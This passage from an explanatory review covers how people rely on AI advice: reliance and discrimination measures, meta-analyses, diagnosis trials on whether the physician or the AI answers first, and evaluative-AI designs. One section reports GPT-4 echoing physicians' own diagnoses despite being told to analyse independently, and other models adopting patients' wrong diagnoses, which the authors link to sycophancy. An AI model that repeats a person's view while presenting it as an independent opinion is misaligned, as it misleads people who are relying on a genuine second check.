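A shift in reliance alone can't easily produce the result in the last row, because people who simply follow an AI more often will recover from fewer of its errors. These students did better on both counts. A plausible reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text, whereas an explanation of a car's price adds little to what the advertisement already contains.

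The groups were small, and a rough calculation puts the true improvement in recovery over the AI's answer alone between 5 and 35 points. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one is probably a copying error. Even with the best support, students corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

The benefit didn't carry over to the other two studies, which used visual puzzles. In one of them, 100 students each solved ten puzzles. Those who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84% of its correct answers but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. Students who instead saw probabilities from a different model recovered from 37.5%. The groups didn't differ significantly on either measure.

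In the remaining study, 27 students saw the advice in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at 49% when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last stage. If the researchers had recorded only the first and last answers, the explanation would have seemed to contribute to an improvement that came entirely from the AI's answer.

### Measuring the loss from each mistake

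A ratio such as over-reliance doesn't show how much accuracy a person would gain by correcting it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, tackle this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the person's first answer and the AI's, and chooses between them as well as the available information allows. They define four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
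- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The behavioural score is what the real person achieved.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real person's score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

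The baseline for the officer is 80, the number of applicants the AI gets right alone. Someone who judged every disagreement correctly would score 92, missing only the eight applicants that both the officer and the AI got wrong. If that person could switch to the AI's answer only 19 times, as the officer did, they would switch only when the AI was right and score 79. The officer scored 73, so he lost 13 points by switching too rarely and 6 by switching in the wrong cases.

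The officer's larger problem is that he follows the AI too little, even though an over-reliance of 55% makes it look as if he should be more suspicious of it. Guo and colleagues raise the same concern about published work, where the usual definitions can indicate both under-reliance and over-reliance in the same experiment.

The benchmark score of 92 is realistic only if the files show which side is right each time. If they give no indication, the officer can't learn when to trust the AI, and the best policy is to follow it every time and score 80. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by judging each case with hindsight, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-back data.

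They applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so an interface that only made people more sceptical would have barely helped.

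### Sensitivity and willingness to follow

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate discrimination from reliance. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Here the signal is correct advice, a hit (H) is following it, and a false alarm (FA) is following wrong advice. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

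d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person separates correct advice from wrong advice. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to follow advice of either kind, and a positive c means they tend to stick with their own answer.

D measures much the same thing as d′ but shrinks when people follow nearly all advice or nearly none. Someone who follows 50% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice has about the same d′ as someone who follows 90% and 78%, but D is 19 points for the first person and 12 for the second.

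These are rough values for the admissions and car experiments, calculated from the published group averages:

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, explainable AI | 71% | 65% | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Admissions, deliberative AI | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.20 |
| Cars, combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Cars, everything shown | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

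In the car experiment, the main change is in c. In the admissions experiment, d′ is three times as high with deliberation, but this figure too includes answers people had reached on their own.

Restricting the analysis to disagreements removes that ambiguity. *Beyond AI advice* analysed disagreements across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time (RAIR) and rejected wrong opposing advice 80% of the time (RSR). These figures add up to 114%, not far above the 100% expected from random switching. They correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were weak at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. The AI was right in roughly six out of ten disagreements, so people would have been right more often if they had switched every time.

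### The comparisons a test needs

A test also needs the right comparison groups, starting with people working alone. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the assistant helped. Neither the car experiment nor the LSAT study had one. The students given the model's explanations scored above the AI's 60%, but they might have done so unaided.

The AI's own score is easy to report and is often the most sobering figure. In the car experiment, the AI scored 75%, while the best-supported participants averaged 66.9%.

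Comparing the deliberative group with a group that receives static advice shows what the discussion adds. For a fair comparison, both groups should see the same recommendation and facts. If the deliberative group answers before seeing the advice, the static-advice group should too.

The last group works without AI for as long as the deliberative group works with it. Without such a group, the benefit in the admissions experiment could come from having more time to think. A stricter version would use the extra time to get a colleague's judgement. *Beyond AI advice* tested a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

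Researchers also have to choose how accurate the AI should be. Guo and colleagues found that in a well-known experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining their judgements. The most informative design might use two AIs, one weaker than the participants and one stronger. People who simply rely on the AI less will do better with the weaker one and worse with the stronger one, while people who get better at telling when the AI is right should do better with both. All of this requires a correct answer to score against, which many questions that groups discuss don't have.

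### What the pooled evidence shows

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, confirm that the choice of comparison matters. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. They measured differences in average scores using Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium-sized effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

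As summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the shortfall varied by task, with human-AI combinations showing losses in decision-making and gains in creating content. Combinations tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss.

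The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the effects, because the rest came from experiments that had not tested the AI alone. Results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked their work on samples of 30 papers per stage.

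Neither meta-analysis is about deliberative assistants or measures discrimination. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI performed better than they did, as one would expect if people mostly benefit by following it. The gain was also larger when the AI gave an explanation, but this is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement, because the car experiment shows how an explanation could produce such a gain through persuasion alone.

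The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in most of them had little opportunity to learn, for example because they were not told whether their decisions had been correct. Humans and AI together did somewhat better in studies where participants got this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The car buyers did not get it, so they could not discover that agreement between the photos and the specifications meant nothing.

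## Should the person or the AI give an opinion first?

In the judge-advisor procedure, people answer first so that researchers can measure the effect of the advice. The order can also affect the decision, and either order carries a risk.

Suppose the admissions officer opens a file and the AI's estimate of 65% is already on the screen. He may start from that figure and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. He avoids this problem if he forms his own view first. But if he then types that view into the chat, the AI may repeat it in its answer, and he would mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

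### What changes when people answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 findings were present. The AI, an image classifier rather than a language model, estimated the likelihood of each finding. One group saw these estimates together with the X-ray, while the other had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

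The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful. Answering first didn't take them longer.

Seeing the AI's figures first seems to have changed radiologists' willingness to follow advice (the criterion, in signal detection terms) more than their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity). The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its figures first could have helped a lot, but the gain was marginal because radiologists who saw them first also accepted more mistakes. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

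The study's definition of a mistake is debatable, though. It counted a finding as "present" if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and Fogliato and colleagues deliberately favoured X-rays on which the panel disagreed.

Order also matters outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (2026), people formed opinions of products from an AI summary and user reviews. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it before the reviews, whereas the reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second. Product ratings have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether this anchoring made anyone's judgement worse.

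People who answer first can still move a long way toward the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but on average they then moved about halfway to the AI's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.51). They gave it more weight under time pressure. In the admissions experiment, both groups with an AI answered first, but the group given static advice moved much further toward the AI than the group with the deliberative assistant, so the order alone evidently doesn't determine how much people rely on an AI.

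### A trial of both orders in diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician give an opinion first with having the AI go first. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. It used the language model GPT-4, customised only with a long prompt.

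The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. The list of diagnoses was worth 3 points, the evidence 12, the final diagnosis 2 and the next steps 2.

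In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote a complete answer using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept their answer.

The system also offered a written synthesis, a table listing each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and brief comments on the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group was meant to see this table automatically, while for the AI-first group it was optional. Physicians in both groups could then discuss the case with the system. One physician pointed out that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the AI conceded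 the mistake.

| | Average score | Difference from conventional resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

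Neither group clearly differed from the AI alone, so the trial doesn't demonstrate complementary performance. The AI's score comes from only 30 answers. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.

The order mattered more for what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these, with an interval of 1.1 to 16. This was a secondary result based on only 4 of the 19 points, but these decisions would affect a patient most directly.

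In the AI-second group, physicians' scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in 12, all but one by a single point. The paper doesn't report separately how physicians did when the AI was wrong, so readers can't calculate over-reliance or discrimination. The AI outscored unaided physicians by about 12 points, so simply following it more would have raised their scores.

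Conversation can't explain all of the improvement either. A third of the AI-second group gave the system only the case and their own answer, yet all of these participants changed something after reading its output. In the AI-first group, only 11% changed anything without further discussion.

### When the second opinion repeats the first

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the model did not always do so, and the team checked this after the trial.

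The researchers took 29 first answers from physicians in the AI-second group, on two of the six cases. They compared these with the AI's analyses from the same group, where the model had received the physician's answer, and with its analyses of the same cases from the AI-first group, where it had not. GPT-4o judged whether two items meant the same thing.

| | AI had not received the physician's answer | AI had received it |
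|---|---|---|
| AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list included all of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The samples are small and the check was unplanned, but the difference in the first row (1 case in 29 against 14) is too large to dismiss as chance. Everett and colleagues connect it with sycophancy. Another, simpler explanation is that a language model generates its answer from everything in the conversation, including any text it is told to ignore.

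Other models are also susceptible. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who offered a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 39 points for GPT-3.5. Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's wrong diagnosis, compared with a third expected by chance. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

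When the AI echoes the person's opinion, their agreement is less informative. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the officer and the AI agreed on 56 and were right about 48 of them, so a shared answer had an 86% chance of being correct. If the AI instead copied the officer's answer on half the files and judged the rest independently, they would agree on 78 applicants but be right about only 54 of them, or 69%. The number of cases in which the AI could correct the officer would fall from 32 to 16.

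It is unknown how much harm the copying did in the trial. The AI's list had room for five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still add two. Everett and colleagues graded the AI's own answers only from the AI-first group, so their results don't show whether its analysis got worse after it received the physician's.

Designers can keep the model from copying the physician's answer by having it analyse the case and saving the result before showing it that answer and asking for a comparison. The admissions assistant's opening opinions are already independent of the officer's, because they come from a regression that never receives the officer's slider settings.

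In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them French, a set of difficult kidney cases. One group worked without AI. The other answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

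These doctors were much more willing to revise their answers than Fogliato's radiologists. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. That is a relative AI reliance of 48%, compared with 34% across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. The doctors still left more than half of these errors uncorrected, so their main problem was under-reliance.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in that group, including those that GPT-5 confirmed. The low count may therefore reflect how rarely the doctors could have been misled, rather than how well they resisted bad advice.

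### The earlier trial without a set procedure

Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to a disappointing result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 50 physicians did the same kind of task in late 2023, with the same six cases and scoring scheme. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT along with conventional resources, and half had conventional resources only.

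Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points was not significant (confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it a carefully developed prompt.

Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to tailoring the model for collaboration. They argue that a better model is an unlikely explanation because the AI alone had similar median scores in both trials (92% and 89.5%). That is a fair argument, but it doesn't show that the synthesis in particular produced the better result.

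The AI-first group's results are the clearest problem for that interpretation. These physicians didn't have to look at the synthesis, yet they scored at least as well as the AI-second group, whose procedure included it. Even in the AI-second group, the system failed to display the synthesis in 10% of cases.

The procedure also ensured that the AI received the whole case, whereas physicians in the earlier trial decided what to ask. With all of that information, the AI produces a complete set of diagnoses, evidence and next steps, which could raise scores even without any comparison of views.

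The participants also differed in their experience with language models. About a third of the physicians with access to GPT-4 in 2023 had used a language model once at most, while only 9% of the physicians in Everett's study had never used one. Training seems to matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken an AI-literacy course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

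The studies also used different comparison groups. Goh and colleagues had a separate group of physicians without AI. Everett and colleagues used the AI-second group's own first answers, so the measured improvement includes anything those physicians would have gained from looking at the case again. People may also put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. In the kidney trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. With AI, the doctors scored 32 points higher than on their own first answers and 20 points higher than the group without AI.

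Everett's trial shows no sign of such a large distortion, since its baseline of 75% is close to the 74% in Goh's. Even so, the two trials' results may differ less than they appear to. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the advantage of Everett's AI-second procedure over open access to GPT-4 between −2 and 11 points, and that of the AI-first procedure between 0 and 16. Researchers would have to randomise physicians to the same procedure with and without the synthesis to find out what it contributes.

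Open access to an AI can help with tasks other than diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on patient management. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Giving the AI's opinion first looks safe when the AI is accurate, because physicians who anchor on its answer are usually anchoring on a correct one. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show what can happen when the AI is wrong.

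*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment didn't vary whether the radiologist or the AI gave an opinion first, so it can't show how many of these errors radiologists would have avoided by rating the mammograms independently first.

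Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations whenever they wanted. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

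Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so these averages include people who never looked at the advice.

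A second opinion on the AI itself may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light, based on ratings from three other language models, beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

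The traffic light gave physicians a reason to doubt particular recommendations, which could have helped them tell correct from incorrect advice. But half of the advice was wrong, so physicians could also have scored higher by becoming more sceptical of all of it and relying on their own judgement. A test with a more typical error rate would help to distinguish these explanations.

During a real consultation, there may be no clear first and second opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates its suggestions throughout. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One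 of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis of doctors who could see it matched it 55.8% of the time. For doctors who couldn't see the suggestions, the figure was 38.8%. Many of the matches were therefore mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, rather than signs of over-reliance. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to be a concern.

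This assistant processes only what the doctor and patient say. If a doctor suspects one disease early and asks only about its symptoms, the assistant gets a one-sided account of the case. Its suggestion could then reflect the doctor's first guess even though the doctor never stated it.

Patients seem to prefer that the doctor go first. In vignette experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after assessing the case independently. Participants saw this order as a safeguard against over-reliance and wrong AI output. The doctor's use of AI affected their willingness to follow the advice somewhat less, but in one of the two experiments they were less willing when the doctor used diagnostic AI from the start than when the doctor used AI in some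 other ways.

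## Should the assistant recommend an answer, or supply evidence, questions and opposing arguments?

Whoever goes first, the assistant has to put something on the screen, and it needn't be an answer. Suppose the admissions officer opens the file of an applicant with a GPA of 3.6, strong letters and weak test scores. A designer could show him any of these:

| Content | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
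| Recommendation | Admit (65%), with the contribution of each attribute |
| Evidence | How strongly the GPA, letters and test scores count for and against each option, with no verdict |
| Question | If middle-ranking universities give high grades, does a 3.6 make this applicant exceptional? |
| Opposing cases | One AI argues for admission, another argues for rejection, and each replies to the other |

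Only a recommendation gives people an answer to follow. When the assistant supplies evidence, questions or opposing arguments instead, researchers can only count how often people reach the answer the model would have given.

### Miller's argument against recommending

Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for tools that offer evidence instead of answers. The person picks the options worth considering, perhaps with help narrowing them down, and the tool supplies evidence on each one, even those the model rates poorly.

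His argument starts from how people reason when they have to explain something. They form hypotheses that would explain an observation, then judge how plausible each one is, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abductive reasoning. Gary Klein and colleagues described a similar process in expert decision-makers, who use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones and then examine these in turn. Good experts look for evidence against each option as well as for it.

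A recommendation interrupts this process by supplying a hypothesis before the person has formed any. Miller thinks people then tend to fixate on a single hypothesis.

In his view, explanations don't fix this. The officer wants to know whether the applicant belongs on the programme, but the explanation covers why the model produced 65%, so he now has to assess the model as well as the applicant. The most common kind of explanation also gives reasons only for the model's answer and against the alternatives, so an officer who leans toward rejection never sees the best case for it.

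Miller warns against tools that suppress intuition in favour of slow analysis, and cites a gastroenterology study in which intuition beat formal hypothesis testing at diagnosis. He also limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring, so it may not suit an officer with 300 files and a deadline.

Withholding a good recommendation deprives people of useful information. If the model is right about 80% of applicants and the officer about 60%, its verdict may be the most useful information on the screen, and hiding it forces him to reconstruct it from the evidence. Removing the verdict prevents people from over-relying on it, but doesn't guarantee better judgement, because bad evidence can still mislead them.

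### Evidence for every option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI and tested it. They measured evidence by its weight in the statistical sense:

weight of evidence = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is an option and *x* is one attribute of the case. Suppose 60% of admitted applicants had strong letters, compared with 20% of rejected ones. Strong letters are three times as common among admitted applicants, so the weight is log 3, or about 1.1. Adding this weight to the log odds triples the odds, which raises a 50% chance of admission to 75% and a 20% chance to 43%. A negative weight counts against the option.

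If the attributes are independent within each option, their weights add up. Le and colleagues also let the person multiply each weight by how much they think the attribute should matter. An officer who thinks an applicant's country is irrelevant can in effect set its multiplier to zero, regardless of the training data.

In the experiment, participants estimated how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price, based on six attributes such as age, location and quality of construction. A simple statistical classifier, not a language model, calculated the evidence. The 302 participants were lay people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, divided into three groups.

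| | Recommendation with its evidence | The same evidence, verdict hidden | Evidence for all three prices, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Departed from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the actual outcome, so people score better when they are confident in right answers and hesitant about wrong ones. The group with evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than the other two groups, but the differences were small.

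This group also appears to have been better at telling good predictions from bad. They matched the model on 76% of the houses it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. With a recommendation, the figures were 82% and 74%. The signal detection measure of this ability, d′, rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. People agreed with the model less often overall, and most of the drop was on houses it got wrong.

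Hiding the verdict was not enough to achieve this. The people who saw the model's evidence without knowing which price it referred to resisted wrong predictions just as well, but they also departed from many of the right ones, and their gap was under 5 points. They agreed with the model less often but showed no sign of being better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

As in the admissions experiment, prior knowledge may explain some of the gap, since Le and colleagues collected no first answers and had no group working without AI. A follow-up makes it less likely that participants were ignoring the tool. The researchers asked 95 new participants to explain their choices, and on 10 of the 12 houses, those given evidence for all three prices cited it more often than the other groups did. Several also noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, which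 a single recommendation would have hidden.

For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone in that group chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

The model was also right about only six of the 12 houses, by design. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the recommendation would produce more correct answers once the model's accuracy reached about 76%. That threshold could be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still pick the other wrong one.

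### An experiment in which the evidence didn't help

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics including age, education, part-time work and whether the person ate meat. The AI was a logistic regression that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

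| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse. But the group using it had the worst average score, barely better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time.

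Many participants made little use of the evidence. To see the arguments for and against, they had to press two separate buttons, and 63% pressed both in every round, usually within a few seconds. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, while people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that the people with evaluative AI had left some of the thinking to it, which Miller's design is meant to prevent. He did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance, so the experiment can't show whether discrimination changed.

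The two experiments differed in several ways that may explain their conflicting results. Kornowicz points out that Le and colleagues displayed the evidence by default, whereas his participants had to request it. However, his participants who saw the evidence immediately still did no better than those given only a recommendation. He also considers his task more objective, and he offered more money per judgement and used four cases instead of 12, which makes each person's score noisier.

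The quality of the recommendations probably mattered more. When a model is right half the time, other kinds of help can easily beat its recommendations, and people lose little if they don't see them. Kornowicz's regression was right three times out of four and scored better alone (0.178) than the people without AI, so its recommendations were useful.

The number of options could be just as important. With three prices, evidence for "medium" doesn't show how "low" compares with "high", so seeing all three sets adds information. With two options, evidence for one counts equally against the other, so the second set only repeats the first with its signs reversed. Evaluative AI then amounts to an explanation without a recommendation. The admissions decision also has two options, so the officer should expect a result closer to Kornowicz's. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied these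 features separately.

### Options that the AI merely mentions

A tool that doesn't recommend an answer still has to name some options, and naming them can influence people. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this in late 2025 with 228 American critical care physicians (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians decided how much intravenous fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

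The AI looked up the 100 most similar past patients and compared death rates under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices seemed better overall than the original doctors', but it did worse in complex cases. The researchers deliberately chose six complex cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had that case's top rating.

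Each physician got advice in one of three formats, and saw one case without advice.

| Format | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The plain recommendation had the best result, significantly better than the list of options to avoid, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. None of the formats differed significantly from working without AI.

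Physicians were more likely to choose treatments the AI mentioned. The share choosing the treatment it recommended rose from 8% without AI to 27% with the recommendation. When the AI instead listed options to consider, the share choosing a listed treatment rose from 16% to 39%. In both formats, the shift was not significantly larger when the advice was good than when it was poor, so the change in outright acceptance appears to reflect a change in how often physicians followed the AI. Warnings also affected their choices. When the AI advised against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 16% to 4%.

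Yet physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, they chose these nearby treatments more often than unaided physicians did (39% compared with 26%, a difference that could be due to chance), and nearby treatments were optimal much more often than those further away. When the advice was good, they chose them less often than unaided physicians did (21% compared with 49%). Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted the advice selectively.

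That would be a form of discrimination between good and poor advice, but much the same shift in neighbouring choices could occur without anyone judging the advice. Suppose every recommendation, good or poor, moves physicians one step closer to it. Many start next to a good recommendation and would end up choosing it. Many start far from a poor one and would end up next to it, where some of the best treatments happened to be. This effect would also tend to increase outright acceptance of good advice, which the study did not clearly find, so the question is open. The officer can choose only "admit" or "reject", so has no neighbouring option.

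The list of options to consider isn't a full test of Miller's idea, because it included two or three treatments and their estimated risks but not the reasons for and against each. Some physicians found the lists more confusing than helpful. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Of the seven physicians who said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, five had seen the single recommendation.

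### Questions about the reasoning

A question can give the officer the same information as an explanation while leaving him to draw the conclusion. Suppose he argues that an applicant from a certain college will struggle because the last student from there did. Instead of explaining that one student proves very little, the assistant could ask him whether one student is enough to judge the college by.

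Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they call AI-framed questioning, in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. The system classifies a statement, then turns the information behind that classification into a question. According to MIT Media Lab, where the team worked, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Those who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those who got the AI's verdict with an ordinary explanation and those who got no feedback.

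This is encouraging, since the task was to tell good arguments from bad ones. But that requires accepting valid statements as well as catching flaws, and a question such as "does this follow?" can make even a valid statement look suspect.

The wording can also reveal the system's answer. Because the system bases its question on its own classification, people may take the question as a polite hint that something is wrong. If the classification is mistaken, the question directs their attention to a problem that isn't there. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, presents the technique as a way to reduce over-reliance but warns that such techniques can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

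### Questions about what the person wants

Before they answer, many assistants now ask clarifying questions to fill in a missing preference, such as whether the officer cares more about research experience or grades. These questions aren't meant to make him examine the advice, and they may lead him to examine it less.

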